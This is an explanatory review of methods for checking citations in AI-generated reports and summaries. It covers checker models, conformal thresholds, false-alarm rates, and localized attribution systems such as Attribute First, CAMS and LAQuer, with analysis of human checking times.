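Paid experts can miss even the errors that a lookup would catch. Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that Deloitte's report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, on the shortage of nurses and doctors, cited several nonexistent studies and attributed them to real researchers. Someone then had to recheck the references in the report, which cost $1.6 million in total, according to Brake (2026) in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*.

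In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents. Organizations named in it had said that its claims about them were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). One false claim, explained in InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), was that an Emirates chatbot could change bookings on its own. Looking up the titles of the cited sources would not have been enough to check the report. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, judged only 5 of its 45 citations sound.

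### Letting a second model check first

A reader could have another model check the citations and then read only the sources where the result is uncertain. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard of this kind for systems that answer questions from scientific papers, described in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. A small model, AttrScore-3B, compares each cited passage with the sentence that cites it and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the passage is to support the sentence.

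If the score is above a threshold, the citation stays. Otherwise the guard uses a word-matching program to look for a better passage among those the system has already retrieved. If AttrScore accepts the new passage, the guard moves the link to it and leaves the sentence unchanged. If not, the guard marks the citation as unverified and leaves the decision to a person. In one case, a sentence said that a certain kind of training might require further alignment to work best. The cited passage compared that training with another method but did not mention alignment, and neither did any other passage, so the guard flagged the citation.

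To set the threshold, Goo and colleagues use *n* citations already known to be unsupported. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and decide what share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss, *α*. The threshold is then the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

Suppose there are 19 known unsupported citations and the guard is allowed to miss 10%. Then *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th lowest score. A new unsupported citation's score could fall below all 19 old scores, between two of them, or above them all, which gives 20 possible positions. If the new citation resembles the old ones, each position is equally likely, and the guard flags it in 18 of the 20.

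This method, called conformal prediction, is guaranteed to catch at least 90% of unsupported citations on average, even if AttrScore is inaccurate. If it is inaccurate, the method will also flag more good citations. The guarantee holds only if the new unsupported citations resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

### Why 90% became 37%

Goo and colleagues set their threshold with QASA, a collection of questions about research papers in which people marked the passages supporting each answer. For unsupported examples, they paired answers with other passages from the same paper. These were easy to reject, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. On new examples of the same kind, the guard caught 90%, as intended.

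They then tried the same threshold on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human judgments of whether a passage supports them. Here the unsupportive passages were about the right subject but did not establish the claim, as is common in real citation errors. These passages scored 0.50 on average, and the guard caught only 37% of them because the rest scored above the threshold. Another threshold, meant to catch 98%, caught 61%.

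Setting the threshold with harder examples would restore the guarantee, but it would also raise the threshold, so more supported citations would fall below it. When the threshold was set with easy examples, the guard missed 63% of the harder errors. At that setting, it created little checking work, flagging only about 3% of citations from OpenScholar and 6% from PaperQA2, two systems that answer questions from the scientific literature.

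The result also depends on which model does the checking. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18% across five checkers, mainly because some were stricter than others. Three of them, compared on 300 cited sentences, mostly agreed on which citations were good. But of the citations that one checker flagged, another accepted 60% to 80%.

### How many false alarms a reader must clear

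Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if few citations are bad. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this for the simpler task of spotting references with invented or wrong details, such as the title or authors. In its main test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones.

Suppose it checks 1,000 references, of which 2% are bad, a share that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. It catches 18 of the 20 bad references but also flags 151 of the 980 good ones, so only 18 of its 169 flags are right. In general,

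share of flags that are right = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

where *p* is the share of references that are bad, *D* the share of bad ones that the checker catches, and *F* the share of good ones that it wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to several checkers.

| Checker | Bad references caught (of 20) | Good references flagged (of 980) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
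| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 20 | 36 | 35% |

For a paper with 50 references, Opus 4.7's rates would mean one bad reference and seven or eight false alarms. GPT-5.1 still had this problem when it searched databases, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and no database is complete. The combination in the last row did much better, but Kim and colleagues developed its database program alongside the test and treat the result as an upper bound.

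For GHOSTCITE, Xu and colleagues audited published papers with a program that flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the flags by hand. Only 739 of the flagged references were invalid, so 71% of the flags were false alarms.

AI research reports have many more bad citations, so a flagged citation is more likely to be bad. But judging whether a source supports a claim is also harder than matching titles. On SciFact, AttrScore at its normal setting caught 54% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 10% of supported ones. GPT-4o, an older and stricter judge, caught 92% but wrongly rejected 54%. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 16 of them unsupported, which is close to the higher rate in OpenBioRQ. At its SciFact rates, AttrScore would flag about 9 bad citations and 8 good ones, so a reader who checked every flag would open 17 sources and miss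 7 bad citations. GPT-4o would flag about 15 bad citations and 45 good ones, so the reader would open 60 sources and miss about one. The SciFact rates come from only 208 examples, and newer models may do better.

### What the checkers leave to the reader

A checker that only accepts or rejects citations doesn't show which part of a claim is supported, and in OpenBioRQ almost half of the citations only partly supported their claims. Such a checker also can't establish whether a claim is true. When Goo and colleagues compared AttrScore's verdicts with the yes-or-no conclusions of medical studies, the two agreed barely more often than by chance.

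A checker also cannot always repair the problems it finds. Most of the claims that the guard correctly flagged in real answers had no support in any of the retrieved passages.

As with AI Overviews, localized attribution would help mainly where the source does support the claim. In the example, the stricter judge flags 60 citations, of which 45 are false alarms. A pointer to the supporting passage would let the reader quickly accept those 45, but the reader would still have to search the cited sources to check the other 15.

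## Attribute First, then Generate: choosing the source passages before writing

AI-Q's agents often had evidence for a sentence but lost the link to it before the report was finished. One way to avoid this is to choose the evidence first, then write each sentence from a few of the chosen passages. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Attribute First, then Generate*. They also defined localized attribution as a task, set requirements for it, and timed people checking the results.

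Later papers have extended or retested the idea. LAQuer, by an overlapping team, finds sources for a phrase the reader selects. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), the model combines source sentences through a series of text operations, and the record of those operations shows which sentences went into each part of the output. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) retests the 2024 method with a newer model and a competing system.

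### Two requirements

The system writes a summary or an answer from supplied or retrieved documents, and each sentence comes with citations to spans in them. Slobodkin and colleagues set two requirements for these spans:

- **Full coverage:** together, the spans cited for a sentence support everything in it.
- **Conciseness:** the spans are as short as they can be while still doing that.

Coverage and conciseness are each easy to achieve alone, by citing every document in full or by citing only three words. Attribute First, then Generate measures coverage with AIS, the share of sentences that people judge fully supported, and AutoAIS, the same share as judged by a model. It measures conciseness by counting the cited tokens per sentence. A token is the unit of text that language models process, roughly three quarters of an English word.

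### From documents to sentences

The prompts include a worked example in which a user asks what color the carpet was at that year's Oscars and why it wasn't red, and the system has several news articles.

**Content selection.** The model copies, word for word, the parts of the articles that answer the question, or the most important parts if the task is a summary. The prompt asks for about 100 words in total for an answer and 200 for a summary. A program then looks for each copied span in the articles and drops any it can't find, which stops the model from citing a passage it made up.

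In the example, the model takes "reimagine the carpet color" from one article, along with a phrase about the move from daytime arrivals to the evening. It takes "The celebrated carpet at the Oscars" and "will be a 'champagne' color this year" from another, leaving out an aside about fashion between them.

**Sentence planning.** The model groups the spans into clusters, one for each sentence it will write, and orders the clusters. The four spans above form one cluster, and two spans from an interview form another.

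**Sentence-by-sentence generation.** The model writes one sentence from each cluster. If it has already written sentences *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ, it looks for the next sentence that maximizes

*p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁)

This is the probability of the next sentence given the sentences so far and *C*ᵢ₊₁, the next cluster of spans. The table shows the result, with the sentences paraphrased.

| Cluster | What its spans contain | Sentence written from it |
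|---|---|---|
| *C*₁ | A new carpet color; the move from daytime to evening; the Oscars carpet; champagne this year | The Oscars red carpet became champagne this year, to suit the move from daytime to evening |
| *C*₂ | The ceremony's early start, in sunshine and heat; guests dressed for a night event | This transition was necessary because the event began early, in the heat, but everybody had dressed for the night |

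The formula includes the earlier sentences because the text reads badly without them. Slobodkin and colleagues compared 113 sentences written with and without this context, and about 30% were more cohesive when the model could see what it had already written. Without the earlier sentences, a summary about the separation of the actors Idina Menzel and Taye Diggs began five sentences in a row with both full names.

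### How the spans become citations

The system cites the spans in the cluster it gave the model for each sentence, so it doesn't have to search for evidence afterwards. These citations are therefore closer to a record of where each sentence came from than the ones Wallat and colleagues studied, many of which pointed to documents the model had not used.

The record can still be incomplete. The model sees the marked spans with the surrounding text of the articles, and it may not follow the prompt's instruction to cover all of the marked text and nothing else. Even in the worked example, the carpet is described as "red", a word that appears in none of the four spans.

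Slobodkin and colleagues compared their system with ALCE, the method from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE prompts a model to write the text and its citations together, with a number in brackets after each sentence. It is a common benchmark, and the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found nine studies that had reused it.

ALCE originally cited 100-word passages, partly because people can check them more easily. Slobodkin and colleagues gave it whole documents, so each of its citations points to a whole document. This made the difference in length between its citations and those of their system much larger. A 100-word passage is about 130 tokens, only two or three times as long as the spans their system cited for a sentence.

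"Attribute First, then Generate" also reports results for writing first and finding the evidence afterwards, using a version of RARR adapted to search the given documents. This method's citations came to about 140 tokens per sentence. Its AutoAIS scores were 67.8% for summaries and 50.2% for answers, compared with 72.8% and 89.3% for the version of Attribute First that was later tested with people.

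### How long the checks took

That version selects the spans first, as in the three steps above, but then plans and writes in a single call to the model, Google's Gemini Pro as of December 2023. The model lists the spans for each draft sentence and then turns the drafts into a finished text, which is another point where it could add something the spans don't contain. When planning and writing were separate steps, AutoAIS was higher for summaries (79.5%) but lower for answers (78.7%).

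The times and AIS scores in the table come from people. The other two columns come from the automatic evaluation.

| Task and system | Cited tokens per sentence | Seconds per check | AIS | Sentences without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ALCE | 844 | 47 | 89.3% | 3.4% |
| Summaries, Attribute First | 75 | 22 | 79.9% | 1.5% |
| Answers, ALCE | 2,153 | 59 | 87.6% | 26.9% |
| Answers, Attribute First | 48 | 35 | 94.4% | 0% |

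Checking time fell by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers. Slobodkin and colleagues describe their citations as 45 times shorter on average, but that figure matches only the result for answers. Citations for summaries were about 11 times shorter.

Support fell by more than nine points in summaries and rose by almost seven in answers. The improvement in answers is probably larger than that, because the human score (AIS) seems to leave out uncited sentences. ALCE's AIS was 87.6%, but if 26.9% of its sentences had no citation, at most 73.1% could have had a supporting one. It is also possible that the annotators happened to see far fewer uncited sentences. Counting uncited sentences as failures would lower ALCE's score to about 64%.

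The two systems' texts were about equally good. Annotators rated both between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 5 for fluency, but rated the answers from Attribute First slightly less helpful (4.5, against 4.7 for ALCE).

The 47 seconds is probably the time annotators took to verify one sentence. A table caption gives it as the time to verify "a text", which could also mean a whole summary, but the annotation screen showed one sentence at a time with its citations. The pay also suggests that the time is per sentence. Slobodkin and colleagues paid $2 for each ALCE text and $1 for each of their own, aiming for about $12 an hour, which allows ten minutes for an ALCE text. If a whole ALCE summary had taken 47 seconds, the annotators would have earned more than $150 an hour.

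Eleven candidates from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk took a qualification round of five tasks, and six of them went on to do the evaluation. Three people rated each of 101 sentences so that the researchers could measure agreement. Kappa was 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so much disagreement about what counts as support, small differences in AIS mean little. The annotators were also paid per text, which gave them an incentive to work quickly when rating either system.

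### Why time fell less than length

In the answers, the cited text shrank by 98%, but the checking time fell by only 41%. One reason for the gap is that people given a whole document don't read all of it. ALCE's citations for a sentence in an answer came to about 1,600 words, which would take almost seven minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute, but the annotators took 59 seconds. They must have skimmed, or searched for a name or a number, so the highlights saved them a quick search rather than a full reading.

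The annotators also checked several sentences from the same text in a row. Each summary drew on about three articles, so by the fifth or sixth sentence an annotator already knew roughly where things were. Someone checking only one sentence lacks that familiarity and might save more time than the annotators did.

The rest of a check, comparing and judging, does not depend on the length of the citation. A simple model separates this part from the reading:

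time = *a* + *b* × length

Here *a* is the fixed time per check and *b* is the time per cited token. Two measurements are enough to work out both:

| | With ALCE | With Attribute First | *b* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 47 = *a* + 844*b* | 22 = *a* + 75*b* | 0.033 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| Answers | 59 = *a* + 2,153*b* | 35 = *a* + 48*b* | 0.011 seconds | about 34 seconds |

On these figures, checking would still take about 20 seconds for a summary sentence and 34 seconds for an answer sentence, however short the citation was. Shortening the spans further would save at most two or three seconds per sentence in summaries and less than one in answers.

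This is only an illustration. A straight line fits any two points, so the data can't show whether the relationship is linear. The two systems also wrote different sentences, some of which may have been harder to check. The values of *b* correspond to about 1,400 and 3,900 words a minute, which are plausible only as skimming speeds.

### When the highlights are incomplete

A short span can leave out part of the evidence, and the lower AIS for summaries suggests that this happened often. Slobodkin and colleagues reply that a reader can always check the full document and will usually find the missing details nearby. Of the 109 sentences that annotators judged not fully supported, about 42% had partial support, and their missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlight or the one next to it. For example, one summary sentence names Obama, while the passage shown for it refers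 only to "the president".

The reply covers fewer than half of the failures, leaving about 63 sentences for which the annotators did not find even partial support in the highlights. Another test suggests that the missing evidence was not always close to the highlights. When the researchers extended each span to the full sentence around it, AutoAIS for the summaries rose only from 72.8% to 75.0%. The same change raised AutoAIS from 48.9% to 83.9% for a small model they had trained to select and group spans in one step.

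Evidence is also missing when a sentence depends on the ones before it. In the carpet example, "this transition" is unclear without the previous sentence, whose spans belong to another cluster. In *LAQuer*, Hirsch and colleagues tested Attribute First on single facts from its output. For summaries, AutoAIS was 80.3% for the facts as written but 58.0% after they rewrote each fact to make sense alone. For answers, it fell only from 88.0% to 83.9%, but when the researchers judged a small sample of the rewritten facts themselves, they found support for just 53.6%.

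Models may also cite less well when the units they cite are small. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into units of 1 to 32 sentences and had four open-weight models cite these units while answering questions. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality was lowest with units of one or two sentences and usually highest with four to eight. It was a median of 40% higher at the best unit size than at the smallest, while the correctness of the answers barely changed.

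In one case, a model correctly answered a question about Alberic III but cited only the sentence that named him, leaving out the following sentences, which contained the relationship in question. These models cited as they wrote, so the figures may not apply to a system that selects its spans first, but evidence spread over several sentences is a problem for both. An interface can reduce this problem by highlighting the span within the surrounding text, as the interface in the timing experiment did.

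### The cost of going back to the document

If the highlights fail, a careful reader has to search the document after all. The 22 seconds for a summary sentence do not include that search. A rough way to include it is

expected time = time with highlights + share of failures × time with whole documents

For summaries, about 20% of sentences lacked full support from their highlights, which gives an expected time of 22 + 0.20 × 47, or about 31 seconds. The saving compared with ALCE falls from 53% to 33%. For answers, the highlights failed for only 5.6% of sentences, so the expected time is 35 + 0.056 × 59, or about 38 seconds, and the saving falls from 41% to 35%. Highlights would stop saving time only if they failed for more than 53% of summary sentences or 41% of answer sentences.

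The estimate assumes that going back to the document takes as much effort as checking against the whole document from the start. It would take less when the missing detail is next to the highlight, and more when the document contains no support. The estimate also assumes that readers notice when a highlight is incomplete and go back.

### Extra computing

Choosing the passages first takes more computation. The version that people tested took about 50 seconds to produce a summary, including 33 seconds to select the spans, while ALCE took 9. It processed 2.3 times as much input because the model had to process the articles again after marking them. The difference was small for answers, which took about 10 seconds compared with 7 for ALCE.

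At the estimated 31 seconds per check, a reader saves about 16 seconds on each summary sentence, so checking three sentences would save more time than the extra 41 seconds the system takes. But the system takes that extra time for every summary, including those that nobody checks, and few people open the sources of Google's AI Overviews. The method makes more sense where checking is part of the job, as in legal or medical work.

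### A second comparison, with a 2026 model

The timing results come from one experiment with a model from 2023. Guan repeated the comparison for news summaries with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and added a new system, CAMS. Attribute First selects spans of the source text, while CAMS has the model list the atomic claims in each article, each with a word-for-word quotation that a program can locate. CAMS then merges claims that state the same fact in different articles, chooses which claims to use and writes sentences from them. It checks each sentence against its sources and repairs or drops any that fail.

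Three graduate students each judged 255 claims per system without knowing which system had produced them. Guan paid them by the hour so they had no reason to rush. The baseline followed ALCE in citing passages rather than whole documents. The last column adds the time spent going back, using the 47-second figure from the 2024 experiment.

| System | Cited tokens per claim | Seconds per check | Claims fully supported | Machine time per summary | Estimated seconds with a return to the documents |
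|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage citations | 95 | 31 | 68% | 10 seconds | 46 |
| Attribute First | 34 | 14 | 82% | 28 seconds | 22 |
| CAMS | 22 | 9 | 89% | 75 seconds | 14 |

Attribute First again cut checking time by more than half, even though the baseline's citations were now less than three times as long as its own. Support also improved, although it had fallen in the 2024 summaries. This may be because the baseline here cited passages, which can miss part of the evidence just as spans can, whereas the earlier baseline cited whole documents, which rarely do.

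A two-point fit to Guan's longest and shortest citations gives very different values from the earlier fit, with 0.3 seconds per token (about 150 words a minute) and a fixed time of only 2 seconds. The students had so little text on the screen that they could read all of it. They also judged single claims, which are quicker to understand than sentences with several facts. So the earlier 20 and 34 seconds depend on the task and are not a lower limit for every check.

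The annotation screen also helped by showing only the cited text, with no way to open the rest of the article. The students marked a claim "not supported" if that text was not enough. The times therefore measure how fast someone can judge a citation and exclude any search for better evidence, which is why the last column matters. Its figures are rough because they combine claims from one experiment with sentences from another.

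Guan also tested whether choosing the evidence first makes citations more accurate. In one version, CAMS wrote from the same claims but added the citations afterwards. Citation precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the normal version, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on the order of the steps. But that version left 11% of the sentences without a citation. Guan concludes that attributing first guarantees a citation for every sentence but doesn't make the citations more accurate. The adapted RARR method may have done badly in the 2024 comparison because it searched poorly, not because it searched after writing.

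A reader who checks a short, accurate citation can also miss a disagreement between sources. In one set of articles about a drug recall, the company blamed an outside supplier's solvent, while investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A summary with passage citations gave only the company's explanation, and a reader who checked the cited passage would have found that it supported the summary. On a collection of news stories chosen for their conflicting reports, Attribute First presented both sides of 22% of the conflicts, compared with 61% for CAMS, which looks for contradictions between claims.

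### Faster checks and wrong answers

Neither timing experiment tested whether the annotators' verdicts were correct. Their judgments were the measure of support, so there was nothing independent to compare them with. If highlights had led annotators to accept a sentence too quickly, the time would have been shorter and the AIS higher.

Some evidence suggests that highlights can have this effect. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question and mark where the answer used them. These highlights point to the question rather than a retrieved document, but the reader makes a similar comparison. People with limited time checked highlighted answers in 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 seconds without highlights, and were better at recognizing correct ones. When the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make them believe it was right.

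## LAQuer: finding the source for a phrase the reader selects

Attribute First links each sentence to its source passages, but a reader who doubts one detail still has to read the passages for the whole sentence. Hirsch and colleagues designed LAQuer, short for "localized attribution queries", for this situation. The reader selects a phrase in a finished answer or summary, and the system looks for the source text that supports it.

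LAQuer criticizes sentence-level attribution because a sentence usually contains several facts. GPT-4o split the texts in the paper's experiment into atomic claims, with an average of 2.6 per sentence. The evidence for two claims in the same sentence may be in different articles, and a system can't predict which claim a reader will doubt.

### A phrase about food labels

The main example in *LAQuer* is an answer to the question "Should GMO food be labeled?" (GMOs are genetically modified organisms). The answer draws on an article from NBC News and one from the health news site STAT. One of its sentences contains the claims that consumers deserve to know what they are eating and that labeling could reduce confusion and distrust. The NBC article supports the first claim, and the STAT article supports the second. Sentence-level attribution marks passages in both articles, so a reader who doubts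 only one claim has to sort through all of them.

With LAQuer, the reader highlights "They deserve to know what they are eating", and the system does the following:

1. It rewrites the phrase so that it makes sense alone (decontextualization). "They" stands for consumers, whom the answer mentioned in the previous sentence. GPT-4o receives the phrase and the whole answer and produces a statement such as "Consumers deserve to know what they are eating."
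2. It matches the rewritten statement with the answer word by word. The highlight now also covers "consumers" in the previous sentence. If the answer came with citations, the system can search the sources of both sentences.
3. It looks for source spans that support the rewritten statement. The NBC article contains the sentence "They have a right to know what is in their food." Here too the reader can't tell who "they" are, so the spans must include the word "consumers" from elsewhere in the article.

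Splitting sentences and rewriting the pieces takes people some time. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which covers answers about video and audio, two annotators started from a draft by Gemini 3 Pro and still needed about 36 seconds per sentence, plus 48 seconds to settle their differences. A reader can resolve a pronoun without writing anything down, but LAQuer still takes over at least some of this work.

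### What the spans must imply

Hirsch and colleagues state the requirement as a formula:

concat(*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ) ⊨ *I*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ | *o*)

Here *o* is the whole answer, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the pieces of it that the reader highlighted, and *I* is what those pieces mean in the context of the answer. The rewritten statement is supposed to capture this meaning. On the left, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the source spans, and "concat" joins them into one text. The symbol ⊨ means "implies". The spans should also contain only what the reader needs for the check.

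Without *I*, the condition would be too easy to meet. A passage about the rights of restaurant owners or farm workers could count as support for "They deserve to know what they are eating", because the condition would not take into account who "they" are.

But the condition applies only to the joined spans, not to the text around them. Suppose an article says, "The company denied that its solvent had contaminated the drug." The span "its solvent had contaminated the drug" implies that the solvent contaminated the drug, which the article does not assert. A reader would notice the denial if the span were highlighted within the article, but not if it were shown alone. AutoAIS could miss it too, since it scores only the text it receives.

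### Two ways to search

LAQuer tests two methods for the last step. The first gives GPT-4o the rewritten statement and the sources and asks it to copy the supporting spans word for word, keeping each as short as possible. A program then looks for each span in the sources and accepts a close match if the copy is slightly wrong. If it finds no match, the system asks GPT-4o again, up to five times. If those attempts also fail, the system uses the citation that came with the answer or, if there was none, all the documents.

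The second method uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token as the model processes a text. Tokens that play similar roles tend to have similar lists. The system runs the question, the sources and the answer through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The system then averages the lists of the highlighted tokens that closely resemble a source token. It finds the source tokens most similar to that average, compares stretches of up to 30 tokens around them, and returns the best match.

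Prompting worked much better. On answers and summaries written without citations, the spans that GPT-4o copied scored 65.1% and 62.5% on AutoAIS, against 19.0% and 18.0% for spans found through hidden states. These scores are for the facts as they appeared in the text, before any rewriting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier researchers had tested the hidden-state method only on citing paragraphs, which is easier than citing a phrase.

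The instructions tell GPT-4o that the statement was generated from the sources and give it no way to report that nothing supports it. So if a reader selects an invented claim, such as the one about mucus in the nasal cycle example, the system will probably return the closest passage, and the reader has to recognize that it doesn't support the claim.

### How much text each check involves

The table lists all of Hirsch and colleagues' estimates, in characters, from the news summaries that people had matched to their sources by hand.

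| What the reader checks | Source phrases | Source sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 128 | 279 | 4,680 |
| A whole sentence | 231 | 485 | 7,227 |

Citing specific phrases for one fact, instead of whole documents for a full sentence, gives the reader 98% less text to read. Selecting one fact but still citing whole documents reduces the text only from 7,227 characters to 4,680, because checking one fact often takes fewer articles than checking a sentence.

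The researchers report that LAQuer requires 54% fewer characters than Attribute First, comparing 128 with 278.5. In their table, however, 278.5 is the figure for linking one fact to whole source sentences. Attribute First links a whole answer sentence to source phrases, which takes 231 characters, so LAQuer requires 45% fewer.

The 45% is 103 characters, or about 17 words, which takes about four seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Selecting the phrase and waiting for the model could easily take longer. The reader may benefit more from not having to work out which of several highlights belongs to the doubted fact, but a character count can't measure that.

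The saving also depends on checking only one fact. Checking two facts separately means reading about 256 characters, more than the 231 for the whole sentence, because facts in the same sentence often share evidence, such as the name of the person they are about. A reader who wants to verify everything would do better with sentence-level highlights.

### How often the short evidence was enough

To test whether LAQuer finds the right phrases, Hirsch and colleagues generated summaries of 65 sets of news articles and answers to 45 questions. They used ALCE, Attribute First, and a model that wrote without citations. They took ten facts from each generated text, had LAQuer find the source spans for each fact, and scored the results with AutoAIS.

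They also judged 160 examples themselves, 20 for each combination of task, generator and type of evidence (with or without LAQuer). Each example probably contained several facts, since 20 yes-or-no verdicts can't average 91.5%. The table shows the results for text written without citations, with prompting as the search method. The support columns are for facts rewritten to stand alone, and the word counts leave out common words such as "the".

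| Task and evidence shown | Words to read | Supported, according to AutoAIS | Supported, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, full documents | 1,682 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Summaries, LAQuer's spans | 32 | 49.7% | 39.0% |
| Answers, full documents | 4,637 | 71.0% | 90.9% |
| Answers, LAQuer's spans | 38 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

In summaries, the text to read shrank by 98%, but the share of facts with sufficient evidence fell by more than half. In answers, that share fell less, though the drop was still large. The standard errors of the figures from human judges range from 2 to 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. The judges were the researchers who built the system, and a larger panel of outsiders might have applied a different standard for sufficient evidence.

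AutoAIS measures a much smaller loss from shortening the evidence than people found, especially in answers (6 points instead of 31). Part of the reason may be that the NLI model fails to detect evidence in very long documents, which lowers its score for the full text. Studies that measure this loss with AutoAIS alone could therefore underestimate it.

Judging by the human figures, a reader who treated an insufficient highlight as a sign of a made-up claim would usually be wrong. In summaries, the spans failed to support 61% of facts, while the full documents failed to support 8.5%. If the samples are comparable, the documents support about six out of seven of the summary facts with failed highlights, and nearly four out of five of those in answers.

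Starting from Attribute First's output did not solve the problem. Its citations were already short. In summaries, LAQuer reduced them further, from 33 words to 15, and human-judged support fell from 54.3% to 31.6%. In answers, support fell only from 53.6% to 50.2%, well within the margin of error. LAQuer can't find a name that isn't in the passages it searches.

### Evidence that leaves out the subject

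The spans often omitted who or what the passage was about. According to one summary sentence, the coming Supreme Court term would address several contentious issues. The model found passages about the issues but no evidence for "Supreme Court". In a long article about the court, most sentences don't need to repeat its name, and instructing the model to keep spans short makes it less likely to add one that includes the name.

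The automatic scores are consistent with this explanation. With the full documents, rewriting the facts made little difference to AutoAIS in summaries (82.2% before and 84.5% after), since the names are somewhere in the text. With LAQuer's spans, rewriting lowered the score from 62.5% to 49.7%. But even before rewriting, the score was about 20 points lower with spans than with full documents, so missing names can't be the whole problem. The paper's claim that LAQuer leads readers to the correct spans in nearly two thirds of cases is based on the scores before rewriting.

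Highlighting the span within the article can make up for a missing name. But if the article discusses both a mayor and a deputy mayor, highlighting only "resigned on Tuesday" could lead the reader to accept a claim about the wrong person.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to prevent this by changing what a citation contains. In their example, someone asks when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer says "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981, the reef faces threats" and goes on to list them. An ordinary sentence-level citation includes the irrelevant threats but not the name of the reef. Their rule drops the threats and adds the nearest earlier clause that names the reef.

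They marked up 800 examples this way. Half needed separate pieces of text, because the main sentence lacked its subject or the answer combined facts from different places. Only 15% fitted the usual pattern of a single complete sentence. The researchers chose the examples to cover different cases, so these shares don't show how common each case is in practice.

Chen and colleagues then trained small models to follow the rule. They scored the results with F1, which is high only if a citation covers the words that people marked and contains little else. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.46 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, all the examples were simple questions with short answers, and a citation that includes most of the marked words may still be insufficient, because the missing word could be the name.

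Another remedy is to show more of the surrounding text. Showing full source sentences instead of phrases adds about 150 characters per fact, or six seconds of reading, though the subject may still be named in an earlier sentence. Wang and colleagues compared citation units of different sizes and found that the best size depended on the task. For one large model, the best size was 16 sentences for summaries of government reports, but four for questions that required combining facts from different places.

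Small units did not always give readers less to look at. For statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, models restricted to single-sentence units cited about nine separate sentences, of which only 30% to 39% were relevant. When Wang and colleagues judged a sample by hand, they often had to read beyond the cited text if the units were one or two sentences long. With units of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. They describe this as an impression and did not time it.

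### Going back to the documents

When the highlighted spans are not enough, the reader has to look further. The amount of text to read can be estimated with the calculation used for Attribute First's checking times. For summaries, it gives 32 words for the spans plus 0.61 × 1,682 for the documents, or about 1,058 words, so the saving compared with reading the documents from the start falls from 98% to 37%. For answers, it gives 38 + 0.405 × 4,637, or about 1,916 words, and the saving falls from 99% to 59%.

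This is a worst case because it assumes that every failed highlight makes the reader go through all the documents. If a reader needed only a tenth of the text after each failure, the saving would be 92% for summaries and 95% for answers. Nobody has measured how much readers read after a failed highlight, and the saving depends more on that than on the length of the spans.

### Simulated readers

Hirsch and colleagues simulated the readers' selections in these tests. GPT-4o split each sentence into facts, and a program marked the words of the sentence that matched each fact. In one example, the fact is that exposing students to texts from different religions promotes understanding, and the highlight covers only the beginning of the sentence and two words near its end. In 88% of cases the program matched all the important words, and in 99% it missed at most one.

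These highlights are probably tidier than the ones readers would make. Each covers one complete fact, while a reader might select only "45 minutes", or half a paragraph. The facts were also sampled at random, and the documents supported about nine in ten of them. Readers would presumably select claims they find suspicious, and more of those may be unsupported, in which case LAQuer would save less reading than it did in the test.

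The experiment didn't time anyone either, so it can't show whether selecting a phrase is faster than reading a few highlights prepared in advance, or whether people would bother to select one.

Each query also takes computation. To find the spans for one phrase, GPT-4o had to process about 25,700 characters for summaries written without citations and about 58,300 for answers. With Attribute First, it needed only about 3,000, because the system searched passages already selected. But LAQuer can also work with an ordinary generator and run only when a reader asks, which suits products where readers rarely check.

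### Better ways to find the spans

Research published in 2026 has improved the search for evidence, though mostly for whole answers or claims written by a model rather than for phrases a reader selects. In *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models*, Balasubramanian, Basu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to split answers that combine information from several passages into parts, then find the source of each part. The trained models matched or exceeded the best commercial models at attribution. Like LAQuer, the training deals with sentences that contain several facts, but the model rather than the reader decides where to divide the text.

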